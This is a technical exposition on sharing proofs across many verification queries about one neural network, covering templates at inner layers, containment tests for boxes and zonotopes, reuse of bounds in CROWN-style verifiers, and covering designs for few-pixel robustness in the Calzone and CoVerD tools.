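# Sharing proofs between verification queries on one neural network

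## Why one network gives rise to many related queries

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on an entire set of inputs, whereas testing can only try some of them. The standard example is an image classifier, which can give a wrong answer after changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change below a given size causes a wrong answer for a given picture.

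Each such proof covers one picture and one kind of change. A claim about the whole classifier requires thousands of these proofs, sometimes millions, all about the same network with the same weights. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* that verifiers nevertheless start each proof from scratch, and proposed sharing work between proofs. The shared work can be a template (a set of values at a middle layer, already proved safe), a conflict (a combination of neuron settings proved impossible), or a single joint proof for several inputs.

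### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. In the networks most relevant here, each layer takes a vector x from the previous layer, computes Ax + b with a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector b, and then replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. This last step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is written ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each entry z of Ax + b belongs to one neuron, which is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. A classifier ends in one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. If the on/off setting of every neuron were fixed in advance, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula and verification would be easy. Verification is hard because there are so many possible settings.

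A query is a question to a verifier about whether a network's output meets a given condition, called the property, for every input in a given set, called the input region. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller et al., 2023) describes the most common case, local robustness. For an image x that the network correctly assigns to class t and a small number ε, the input region is the set of all images z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, so each pixel may change by at most ε, independently of the others. The property is that class t scores higher than every other class.

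Some queries involve inputs other than images. One long-used set of test problems comes from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Each network's five inputs describe the situation in the air, and a typical property rules out certain advisories for a range of situations.

Many verifiers check whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input in the region whose output falls in a forbidden set. Using terms from logic solvers, they return "SAT" if there is one, so the property fails, and "UNSAT" if there is none, so the property holds. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, so all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

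### Pushing a shape through the layers

The faster approach uses approximation. The verifier encloses the input region in a simple shape and then computes, layer by layer, a new shape that contains everything the layer can produce. Each of these shapes is called an abstract state. If the last one, which contains all possible scores, satisfies the property, then every real output does too. But the last shape usually also contains points that no input reaches, so the property may still hold when the check fails, and the verifier returns "unknown". Such a verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved, but it is incomplete because it can fail to prove a true one.

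A toy network shows where the slack comes from. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output a + b. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. The property to verify is that the output stays below 1.5.

The simplest abstract state is a box, which gives each neuron an interval. Here a and b each get the interval from 0 to 1, so their sum gets the interval from 0 to 2. The verifier returns "unknown" for a true property because the box doesn't record that a and b are never large together.

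A zonotope does record this sort of thing. It writes each neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which ranges from −1 to 1, so that two neurons built from the same noise term vary together. Linear steps keep this form exactly. A ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive, with range from l to u, does not, and the usual rule replaces it with λz + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −λl/2 and e is a fresh noise term that absorbs the error. In the toy network λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.25, which gives

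a = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁ and b = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂.

The x terms cancel in the sum, leaving 0.5 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂, which lies between 0 and 1, and this proves the property. The zonotope is not always tighter than the box, though. The output a − b has a true range of −1 to 1, which the box gives exactly, while the same zonotope rule gives −1.5 to 1.5. Boxes also need much less memory and computation, since they use only two numbers per neuron.

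Both neurons in the example are unstable: zero lies strictly inside the range of z, so the neuron is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, identify the ReLU step at such neurons as the main source of lost precision. A stable neuron, one that is always on or always off over the whole region, costs nothing there, because ReLU then either copies its input or returns zero. Shrink the toy region to x between 0.2 and 0.8 and a is always on, b always off, and both kinds of shape return the exact range. In a deep network the effect compounds. Slack from unstable neurons in one layer widens the ranges in the next, which makes more neurons unstable there, until the final shape is too loose to prove anything. (A box also loses precision in the linear steps, whenever it adds up neurons that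 in reality move together.)

### Working through the cases

A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. One way to build one is to hand the query to an optimiser for mixed-integer linear programs (MILP), which are linear constraints in which some variables may only take whole values. The output y of an unstable neuron with input z between l and u obeys

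y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

Setting δ to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0, so δ is the neuron's on/off setting. Stable neurons need no such variable, which is one reason verifiers compute tight ranges before calling the optimiser.

The other way is branch-and-bound. The verifier first computes a quick shape-based bound for the whole query. If that is inconclusive, it picks an unstable neuron, splits the query into one case with the neuron on and one with it off, and bounds each case again. In the toy network, a single split is enough. With a on, x is at least 0, which turns b off, and the output is x. With a off, the output is −x. Neither output exceeds 1. In general the cases form a tree, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes. A branch closes when its bounds show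 that no input in it can violate the property, and the search stops as soon as the verifier finds a real violation. Some verifiers split the input region instead of the neurons, which works well when the network has only a few inputs.

The tree can double in size with each further level of splits, so completeness often holds only in theory. In practice, complete verifiers run under a time limit, and hard queries time out.

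### Where the families come from

The simplest family of related queries comes from a test set. A robust classifier is usually judged by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved local robustness, so every image is a query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark whose proposer ran α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. Run one after another, those queries alone would take nearly 35 days of computing without producing an answer. For one of the networks, 14.33% of queries timed out.

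Other families of queries come from a single image. An adversarial patch is a small square, placed anywhere on the image, in which an attacker may set the pixels to any value. To prove a classifier safe against a 2×2 patch, a verifier has to cover every position. There are 31 × 31 = 961 positions on a 32×32 image and 27 × 27 = 729 on a 28×28 image, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST data set. For a test set of 10,000 digits, that makes 7.29 million queries about one network.

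Few-pixel attacks give rise to even more queries, because the attacker may change any k pixels and each choice of pixels gives its own region. A 28×28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, about 80 million triples and about 15.6 billion sets of four. Practical methods cover many choices with one larger set of pixels instead of posing a query for each.

Rotations produce a family of queries for a different reason. Turning a picture by every angle between, for example, −10 and 10 degrees gives a curved set of images, because each new pixel value is interpolated from old ones. A box or zonotope around the whole set would be far too loose to be useful. Verifiers therefore cut the range of angles into thin slices, enclose the images from each slice separately and pose one query per slice. Das and colleagues put the typical number of queries per image at a few hundred in the settings where earlier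 work had found template reuse worthwhile.

Then there are analyses that call a verifier as a subroutine, where the answer to one query decides what the next one will be. Elsaleh and colleagues study three:

- The search for the largest safe radius around an image. The procedure is a binary search on ε. A proof at some ε raises the lower bound, a violation lowers the upper bound, and the next query tests a value in between. Starting from an interval of length 1, a precision of 0.001 takes ten queries.
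- Input splitting. When a query times out, the procedure cuts the input region in half along its widest side and tries the two halves, then halves those if necessary.
- Explanations of a prediction. The aim is a smallest possible set of pixels that fixes the answer on its own: hold these pixels at their values, let all others vary freely, and the predicted class never changes. The search frees groups of pixels and puts some of them back, with a query at each step.

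Text classification also produces families of related queries. The safeNLP benchmark, also in the 2026 competition, has 1,080 queries. Each covers a small box of numerical sentence representations, drawn around altered versions of one sentence, and requires the same classification throughout the box.

The queries in a family can be related in different ways, which affects how their proofs can be shared. In a radius search, each smaller input region lies inside every larger one. The regions for two patch positions on the same image both contain the unaltered image, and the patches may overlap in a few pixels, but neither region contains the other. The regions around two different test images may have no inputs in common, and in that case any overlap between their proofs has to arise in later layers of the network.

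### How verifiers are run and scored

The field compares tools mainly through VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Its rules do little to reward tools for exploiting any of these relations. The organisers run each tool on a series of instances, each consisting of one query, its network and a time limit. In the 2026 edition, a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing. Speed within the limit did not count. By the 2025 edition, the organisers had already dropped the bonus that earlier editions gave to the fastest tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

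More important for reuse, each instance is run separately with its own time limit. Brix and colleagues describe the instances as "evaluated in isolation", with the organisers shutting the tool down after each one. They saw this as a departure from practice, where people usually check many properties of the same network. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) made the same point in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, noting that real users incur a tool's start-up overhead once. Brix and colleagues suggested giving each tool a batch of properties with one shared time limit, and named proof sharing as something that could then help. Three years later, Ladner and colleagues still list a batch-processing mode among ideas for future competitions. In 2026 each team supplied a script that runs its tool on one network file, one specification and one time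 limit. Reusing proofs from earlier queries therefore gains a tool nothing under the current rules.

The choice of problems in VNN-COMP also limits what it shows about proof sharing. A 2026 traffic-sign benchmark tests three images per network at five values of ε each. These queries are nested, like those in a radius search, but each is run from scratch. Several image benchmarks exclude every query that a quick bound-propagation pass could prove, to keep the contest interesting. Templates speed up that kind of proof. A high place in VNN-COMP is good evidence that a tool is strong on hard, isolated queries, but it doesn't show how fast the tool would verify 729 patch positions.

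### Two neighbouring subjects

Running many independent queries in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU) saves time in a different way from proof sharing. CORA, one of the 2026 entrants, passes batches of zonotopes through a network at once, and the leading branch-and-bound tools also process their cases in batches. Batching reduces the average time per query, but every query still goes through every layer, and a proof for one is not reused for the others. The two methods can be combined, but a speed-up from proof sharing over a one-at-a-time baseline will not necessarily carry over to a batched one.

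Other research covers reuse between versions of a network, for instance after its weights have been rounded to save memory. Elsaleh and colleagues place several earlier methods in this group, including IVAN, which carries successful case splits from one network over to a modified one, and FANC, which transfers abstract states between approximate copies of a network. In that setting the query stays much the same but the weights change, so an old proof can only guide the search, and the verifier has to prove the result again. When the network is fixed, a statement proved about its later layers stays true for every subsequent query, and the verifier only has to show that the statement applies to the new query.

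## Establishing that one proof settles another query

Write I for a query's input region, N(I) for the set of all outputs the network N produces on it, and P for the set of outputs that meet the property. The query holds exactly when N(I) lies inside P. Now take a new query about the same network, with region I′ and acceptable outputs P′. If I′ lies inside I and P lies inside P′, then

N(I′) ⊆ N(I) ⊆ P ⊆ P′,

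so a proof of the old query also proves the new one. A proof for every image within 0.1 of a picture therefore settles the question for every smaller distance. It also settles every weaker property, meaning one that accepts more outputs. Once a verifier has shown that class 7 outscores all nine other digits on a region, it has also shown that class 7 outscores class 1 there.

Unlike a proof, a counterexample carries over from smaller regions to larger ones. It is a single input z, so it refutes every query whose region contains z and whose property the output N(z) violates. Any region that contains the original one also contains z. A smaller or overlapping region may not, so the tool has to check, which takes almost no compute and sometimes settles the query. Suppose a radius search at ε = 0.1 finds a violating image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.07. That image refutes every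 ε from 0.07 upwards, so the search can continue below 0.07 instead of below 0.1.

Neither an "unknown" result nor a timeout from a complete verifier settles any other query. A verifier can fail on a small region and still succeed on a larger one that contains it, because zonotope verification is not monotone in ε, as Fischer and colleagues point out. For example, let y = ReLU(x) − x/2, which equals |x|/2, and let the property be y > −0.05. For x between −1 and 1, the zonotope rule has λ = 1/2, the x terms cancel, and y = 0.25 + 0.25e, where e lies between −1 and 1. This is at least 0, so the property is proved. For the smaller interval from −0.5 to 1, λ is 2/3 and y becomes x/6 + 1/6 + e/6, which can fall to about −0.083. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" on part of a region where it has already proved the property. A tool avoids this problem if it stores the first proof and checks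 whether the new input region lies inside the old one.

### Matching at an inner layer

Many related queries, such as those for two patch positions, have input regions that don't nest, but a verifier can compare the queries after a few layers instead. Suppose it has proved that every point in a set T of values at a template layer k leads to an output that meets the property. T can then serve as a template. For a new query, the verifier pushes the input region through only the first k layers, which gives an abstract state S. If S lies inside T, the property holds for the new query and the verifier skips the remaining layers.

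A network small enough to work by hand shows a match and a miss. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and its output is a margin, y = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5, which one can read as the lead of the correct class over its rival. The property is y > 0. All abstract states are boxes.

| Region | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Smallest y the box allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
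| A | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 | not needed |
| C | 1 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.3 to 2.0 | 0.4 to 1.1 | 1.7 |

In region A, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU limits h₂ to between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 0 − 1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the property holds. This proof depends on A only through the intervals for h₁ and h₂, so any input that puts h₁ and h₂ in the box [0, 2] × [0, 1] also has a margin of at least 0.5. This makes the box a template.

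Region B is not inside A, because x₁ can exceed 1, but its layer state is inside the template in both coordinates, so the verifier can stop after one layer. In region C, h₂ reaches 1.1, above the template's limit of 1, so the match fails. The verifier continues from the state it already has and gets 1.3 − 1.1 + 1.5 = 1.7. This is a larger margin than in the proof for A, so a failed match is not evidence against a query.

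The template could also have been wider. In this network, a box is safe whenever the upper bound of its h₂ interval exceeds the lower bound of its h₁ interval by less than 1.5. Raising the limit on h₂ from 1 to 1.4 still leaves a margin of at least 0.1 and lets C match as well. Tools widen their templates in a similar way before storing them.

Matches like B's occur in trained networks. Fischer and colleagues took a robustly trained MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons and compared the box state of a random 2×2 patch with that of the ε = 0.1 region around the same image. The patch's state lay inside the ε region's state in 61% of cases after the first layer and in 83% after the fifth. At the input, the patch region is never inside the ε region, because the patch's pixels may take any value.

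### Soundness and precision

Fischer and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure for a family of queries. The tool first obtains a set of templates, each with its own proof. For each query, it pushes the input region to the template layer, compares the resulting state S with each template in turn, and records the property as proved at the first match. If nothing matches, it pushes S through the tail and checks the property in the usual way. They prove two theorems about this procedure.

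The procedure is sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved, if the verifier that handles the queries is sound and every point of every template leads to an output that meets the property.

The proof has two cases. Suppose first that S matched a template T. Because the verifier is sound, the layer-k values of every input in the region lie in S and therefore in T, and every point in T leads to an acceptable output. If S matched no template, the result came from an ordinary run of a sound verifier.

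The theorem puts no condition on where a template came from. It may come from a different image, from a different kind of perturbation, from a slower and more exact verifier, or from a guess, so long as somebody has proved the set itself. (It must also be a proof of the right property: a set certified for "class 7 wins" is useless for an image of a 3.)

A template must itself be proved to satisfy the property, and a proof for a smaller set inside it is not enough. For example, if we enlarge the toy region to D, with x₁ from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 0 to 1, a zonotope proves the property there with a margin of at least 0.83. The zonotope's bounding box at the hidden layer contains the point h₁ = 0, h₂ = 2, where the margin is −0.5. No input in D produces that point, so the proof for D still holds, but the box is not a valid template. A tool that stores boxes has to prove the property for each box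 separately, or shrink the box until a proof succeeds.

Rounding error is a smaller concern. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a bound-propagation tool that, like the other leading tools, uses floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error. Sharing proofs spreads such errors, because an error in a template's proof affects every query that matches the template instead of just one.

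**Precision.** Write V(I, N) for the final abstract state that the verifier V computes for region I on network N. If stopping at layer k and restarting from the state there gives the same result as an uninterrupted run, that is, if

V(V(I, first k layers), tail) = V(I, N),

then the procedure proves every query that V proves on its own.

The procedure proves every query that V can prove. If the query matches a template, the procedure proves it at once. Otherwise, it restarts from S and, by assumption, reaches the same final state as V's own run, so the check succeeds as it does for V.

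The condition holds whenever each layer's abstract state depends only on the states before it and the verifier passes on all the information it has computed, as box and zonotope verifiers do. It can fail for verifiers that trace the margin back to the inputs, as region B shows. On B both neurons are always on, so the margin is exactly 2x₂ + 1.5 and its minimum is 2.1. If the verifier keeps only a box at the hidden layer and restarts from that, the best lower bound it can prove is 1.2 − 0.9 + 1.5 = 1.8. If the property were y > 2, only the uninterrupted run would prove it. Verifiers that tune their treatment of early layers to the final output, as α-CROWN does, also break the condition, because at layer k there is no final output yet to tune to. Fischer and colleagues rerun the verifier on the whole network after a failed match, which restores the precision but requires a second pass through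 the first k layers.

Sharing can in principle prove more queries than V alone. If an exact method has certified a template, any query that matches it is proved, including queries that V might fail to prove because it analyzes the tail less precisely. Fischer and colleagues certified some of their templates with a MILP solver and looked for this effect, but did not see it in their experiments.

By design, the procedure compares S with one template at a time, so it misses cases where no single template contains S but two together cover it. The property holds in those cases, but the procedure finds no match and runs the tail.

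### What the containment test costs

The verifier runs the test for every query, against as many templates as it takes to find a match, so the test has to take much less computation than the tail. Whether it does depends almost entirely on the shapes. The table follows the classification by Fischer and colleagues, in which "polyhedron" means the kind that the DeepPoly verifier computes.

| Query's state | Template is a box | Template is a zonotope | Template is a polyhedron |
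|---|---|---|---|
| Box | two comparisons per neuron | infeasible in general | linear program, too slow in practice |
| Zonotope | bounding box, then two comparisons per neuron | infeasible in general | infeasible in general |
| Polyhedron | bounding box, then two comparisons per neuron | infeasible in general | linear program, too slow in practice |

Against a box, S passes if its interval for each neuron starts no lower and ends no higher than the template's. For a layer of 200 neurons that is 400 comparisons. A zonotope c + Me, with centre c, one column of the matrix M per noise term and every entry of e between −1 and 1, needs a bounding box first. Neuron i ranges over

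cᵢ ± Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|.

Testing the zonotope's bounding box gives the same result as testing the zonotope itself, because a shape lies inside a box exactly when its bounding box does. Computing the bounding box takes one addition per entry of M, whereas pushing the zonotope through another layer of 200 neurons takes 200 multiplications per entry. If the test fails, the verifier discards the bounding box and continues from the zonotope, so the precision theorem still applies.

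Containment is awkward to test for DeepPoly's polyhedra because the shape at layer k is defined partly by earlier layers, so the test has to reason about those layers too. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which each neuron has an interval, plus a lower and an upper bound written as linear expressions in earlier neurons. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues note in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) that containment is easy to test when the outer shape is given as a plain list of inequalities. One maximises each inequality's left-hand side over the inner shape and compares the result with the right-hand side.

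Zonotope templates keep the relations between neurons that boxes discard, but it is hard to check whether a zonotope contains a given set. Even for a single point, this requires solving a linear program to find values of the zonotope's noise terms that produce the point. For a box, one can check every corner, but a box over 200 neurons has 2²⁰⁰ corners. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that plain enumeration is essentially optimal in general under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that, roughly, a basic logic problem needs exponential time.

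Eisenbrand and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that tests containment to within a factor of order √(d/log d) in d dimensions. This is the best possible factor when the algorithm can only check whether single points belong to the outer shape. For 200 neurons the square root is about 6, before a constant factor, so a query would have to fit with a lot of room to spare. The algorithm is also randomised and has a small probability of wrongly reporting containment, so its answer can't serve as a proof.

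An approximate test is much better suited to the job if its only possible error is missing a match. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) gives linear conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for containment. If the conditions fail, the verifier runs the tail, so the method remains sound. However, it requires solving a linear program for each pair of query and template.

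So in practice templates are boxes, and Das and colleagues still use them in 2026. They note that containment limits how general a box can be. If a query's state before the ReLU lies inside a template's, every neuron that is unstable for the query must also be unstable in the template, so a template must include the unstable neurons of every query it covers.

Fischer and colleagues also tried a middle course, a box with some corners cut off. Each cut is a half-space, a linear inequality on the layer's values, so the template is

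{ z in the box : Gz ≤ g },

with one row of G and one entry of g per cut. In the toy network, the box [0, 3] × [0, 2] is not certifiable, because the corner h₁ = 0, h₂ = 2 has a margin of −0.5. Add the cut h₂ − h₁ ≤ 1 and every remaining point has a margin of at least 0.5. The template is now much larger than A's.

The test has two parts. The bounding box of S must lie inside the box, as before, and for each row i the largest value of that row over S must not exceed its limit:

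(Gc)ᵢ + Σⱼ |(GM)ᵢⱼ| ≤ gᵢ.

For region C, the zonotope state is h₁ = 1.65 + 0.2e₁ + 0.15e₂ and h₂ = 0.75 + 0.2e₁ − 0.15e₂. Its bounding box fits. In the row for h₂ − h₁, the centre contributes −0.9, the e₁ terms cancel, and e₂ adds at most 0.3. The largest value is therefore −0.6, which is under the limit of 1, so the query matches.

The extra computation is the product GM. With 30 cuts on a layer of 200 neurons, it takes 30 multiplications per entry of M, compared with 200 for pushing the zonotope through another layer of the same width. Testing seven such templates therefore takes more arithmetic than the next layer would. Fischer and colleagues found that the cuts produced more matches than plain boxes but slightly longer total times.

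### Several properties over one region

In another common case, the region stays fixed and only the property changes. Robustness of a digit classifier consists of nine properties, each comparing the correct class with one of the other classes, and a user may later ask about other properties on the same region.

For verifiers that push shapes forward, this is easy. The verifier computes the final abstract state without knowing the property, so it can test that one state against any property later. If the state is a zonotope c + Me, the smallest value of a linear combination aᵀy of the outputs is

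aᵀc − Σⱼ |(aᵀM)ⱼ|,

and each new comparison costs one such sum. It pays to store the whole zonotope and not just an interval for each score. On region B of the toy network, intervals for h₁ and h₂ give a margin of at least 1.8, and the zonotope gives the exact 2.1.

Star sets work the same way but can describe the outputs in more detail. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a verification tool of that name, defines a star as the set of points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients satisfy linear constraints Pα ≤ q. A box with cut corners is one example. Testing a linear property on a star means solving a small linear program over α. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) explains that the Exact Star method computes precisely the set of reachable outputs, so the stored set gives a definite yes or no for any later property, but the method is often infeasible for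 large networks. The Approximate Star method takes less computation and gives a set that contains all the reachable outputs. This set can confirm a later property but can't refute one.

Most of the strongest verifiers work backward, which makes it less straightforward to establish that one proof settles another query. Backward bound propagation, the technique behind CROWN and α-CROWN, starts from one linear combination of outputs, such as the score of class 7 minus the score of class 1. It rewrites this combination in terms of the previous layer and replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line that bounds it from below or above, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Repeating this back to the input leaves a linear function of the pixels, whose minimum over a box can be computed directly.

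To draw those lines, the verifier needs a range [l, u] for the input of every hidden neuron. *Fast and Complete* (2020), the paper that introduced α-CROWN, describes computing these intermediate bounds by the same method, treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output and propagating backward from there. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write out the recursion in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, and their formula for these ranges does not include the output comparison. LeCates and Wu describe the same split in Luna. Passes that start from a hidden layer begin with the identity matrix, which has one row per neuron, and only the last pass begins with the matrix C, which has one row per output comparison.

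Sharing the intermediate bounds means extra comparisons take very little compute. In a network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons and ten classes, bounding the second hidden layer means carrying 200 rows back through one ReLU layer, the third means 200 rows through two, and so on up to six, for a total of 200 × 21 = 4,200 row-steps. The nine comparisons of the final pass add 9 × 7 = 63. Luna skips the backward passes for stable neurons, which lowers the 4,200, but in most networks computing the intermediate bounds is still most of the work. Plain CROWN uses fixed lines, so with shared bounds each comparison gets exactly the bound it would have got alone.

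α-CROWN complicates this. For an unstable neuron with input z, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(z), so α-CROWN treats the slope α as adjustable and improves it by gradient descent. The best slope depends on the property. Let z range from −1 to 1 and consider two properties, ReLU(z) > −0.1 and ReLU(z) − z > −0.1. Both are true. With slope α, the lower bound for ReLU(z) is −α, so that proof needs α below 0.1. The lower bound for ReLU(z) − z is −(1 − α), so that proof needs α above 0.9. No single slope proves both. The two bounds always add up to −1, so gradient descent on their sum has nothing to improve.

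This kind of summed objective is common. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes that linear properties can be checked independently, and when there are several, its method minimises the sum of their violations. Luna's loss also sums the output bounds, but Luna optimises the lower and upper bounds on the same output in separate runs, which takes more computation. These bounds are two properties with opposite signs, and LeCates and Wu report that giving both the same slopes often makes the bounds less precise.

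Optimising separately for each comparison is precise but takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) states that T steps of optimisation require T full backward passes. Luna reruns the entire CROWN analysis at each step, including the passes for the hidden layers, because it adjusts the slopes there too. With the 20 steps LeCates and Wu used in their tests, optimising nine comparisons one at a time would take 180 reruns, and the comparisons would no longer share the intermediate bounds that made plain CROWN so efficient.

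Intermediate bounds shared between properties are fixed, which limits what the final pass can prove. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which added case splits to α-CROWN, calls precomputed intermediate bounds "far from optimal". When its optimiser can also tighten them, it can outperform even a linear-programming verifier that must keep them fixed.

Intermediate bounds tuned for one comparison remain sound for every other comparison on the same region, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. They may be looser than necessary, since an optimiser that targets only the output may loosen a hidden neuron's range if that improves the output bound. Luna guards against this by keeping the tightest range found so far for each neuron. A tool could do the same across properties by starting each new comparison from the tightest ranges found in earlier ones, and optimising further only if those ranges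 don't prove it.

The linear bounds on the outputs are reusable too. *GEAR* (2026), which describes a global optimisation solver built on the same kind of bound propagation, stores one linear lower bound per output and combines them with nonnegative weights to bound a combination of outputs. With m stored bounds over n inputs, this takes on the order of mn operations and no new pass through the network. The result is valid, but it can be weaker than the bound from a fresh pass on the combination. With z from −1 to 1 again, the best stored bound for ReLU(z) is 0 and the stored bound for −z is −z. Adding them gives −1 as the lower bound for ReLU(z) − z. A fresh pass can choose the slope 1, so that the z terms cancel, and gives the true minimum of 0.

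## Covering many small input regions with fewer large ones

One proof can settle many queries without a template if its input region contains all of theirs. For example, a 2×2 patch has 729 possible positions on a 28×28 image. A 4×4 patch contains nine of these positions, and 81 such patches, placed three pixels apart, contain all 729. Proving the classifier safe against those 81 patches therefore proves it safe against every 2×2 patch, with a ninth as many proofs. But the attacker in each larger proof controls 16 pixels instead of 4, so some proofs may fail even though no 2×2 patch can fool the classifier, and each failure adds work.

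Researchers have taken this idea furthest for few-pixel attacks, in which the attacker may set any t pixels to any values. The verifier can let a larger set of k pixels vary freely and hold the rest of the image fixed. This input region is a box, which almost any verifier can handle, and one robustness proof for it rules out every attack on any t of those k pixels.

### Covering designs

To prove the whole image safe this way, a verifier needs a collection of pixel sets such that every choice of t pixels lies inside at least one set. If the image has v pixels and each set contains k of them, mathematicians call the collection a covering design and its sets blocks.

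A 28×28 image has 784 pixels and 80,007,984 triples of pixels. A block of 50 pixels contains 50 · 49 · 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples, so covering every triple takes at least 80,007,984 / 19,600 ≈ 4,082.04 blocks, which rounds up to 4,083. With one proof per block, that minimum is almost 20,000 times fewer proofs than one per triple.

Real designs need more blocks because the blocks overlap. For example, four pixels A, B, C and D form six pairs, and a block of three pixels contains three pairs. Any two such blocks share a pair, so together they cover only five. The smallest design therefore has three blocks, such as ABC, ABD and ACD.

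The Schönheim bound is sharper because it rounds up at every stage instead of once at the end. A block that contains a given pair of the 784 pixels has room for 48 others. The pair must be covered with each of the remaining 782 pixels, so at least 17 blocks contain it. Each pixel belongs to 783 pairs, and a block containing that pixel includes 49 of them. Since each pair is in at least 17 blocks, each pixel is in at least 272. Each block holds 50 pixels, so covering all 784 pixels 272 times requires at least 4,265 blocks.

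The number of blocks needed rises steeply with t. Covering every set of four pixels with 50-pixel blocks takes at least 67,832 blocks, and covering every set of five takes more than 1.15 million.

### Calzone

In 2023, Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen used covering designs to build Calzone, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks. According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), Calzone first looks for a good block size. It draws 400 random pixel sets of each size, up to 99 pixels, and runs GPUPoly, a fast incomplete verifier, on each set's box. This gives an estimated success rate p(k) and an average running time c(k) for each size k.

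Calzone then uses these estimates to plan ahead. If a block of size k fails, the tool will have to cover it with smaller blocks of some size k′. Write n(k, k′) for the number of smaller blocks this takes. In outline, the expected time to deal with one block is

T(k) = c(k) + (1 − p(k)) · n(k, k′) · T(k′).

The tool works up from the smallest blocks, finding the k′ that minimises T(k) for each k. It then chooses as its starting size the one with the lowest predicted total over the whole image. This prediction is likely to be optimistic, because a block that has failed probably contains sensitive pixels, so its subsets will fail more often than random sets of the same size.

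With the plan fixed, Calzone covers the image with blocks of the starting size and submits the box for each block to GPUPoly. If every proof succeeds, the image is robust to all t-pixel attacks. A failed proof doesn't refute robustness, because even a real misclassified image in the box may differ from the original in more than the t pixels the attacker is allowed to change. Calzone therefore covers the failed block with smaller ones, as planned, and does the same for any of those that fail.

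Blocks that keep failing eventually shrink to t pixels, and Calzone passes those to a MILP solver. At that size, the box contains exactly the images an attacker can make by changing those t pixels, so any violation the solver finds is a real attack on the original query.

The best starting block size depends on how often large blocks fail. Suppose every verifier call takes the same time, every block of 50 pixels can be proved, and covering designs are as small as the Schönheim bound allows. Covering all triples of pixels in a 28×28 image then takes 4,265 calls with blocks of 50. Blocks of 100 initially take only 502 calls, but each block that fails must be replaced by 14 blocks of 50. Starting at 100 is faster as long as no more than about 53% of those blocks fail. If they all fail, the total is 502 + 502 × 14 = 7,530 calls, which is 3,265 more than starting at 50. Only 502 of these extra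 calls are the failed attempts at 100. The rest are needed because 502 separate small coverings overlap much more than one covering of the whole image.

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen ran Calzone on several image classifiers with t up to 5. It typically took a few minutes per image, and a few hours on the hardest cases. The method they compared it with, which used a MILP solver on the whole problem, failed to scale at t = 3.

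### Unequal blocks

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* introduced the successor, CoVerD, which changed how the verifier chooses and builds coverings. A standard covering design has blocks of one size, but the verifier can use blocks of different sizes, which makes some very efficient coverings available.

One example comes from finite geometry, where a certain three-dimensional space has 4,369 points and 4,369 planes. Each plane contains 273 points, and any three points lie on a common plane. If we assign each of the 784 pixels to a different point and delete the other points, the pixels left on each plane form a block, and every triple of pixels lies in some block. The 4,369 blocks vary in size, with an average of 49 pixels. Their number is close to the minimum of 4,265 for equal blocks of 50.

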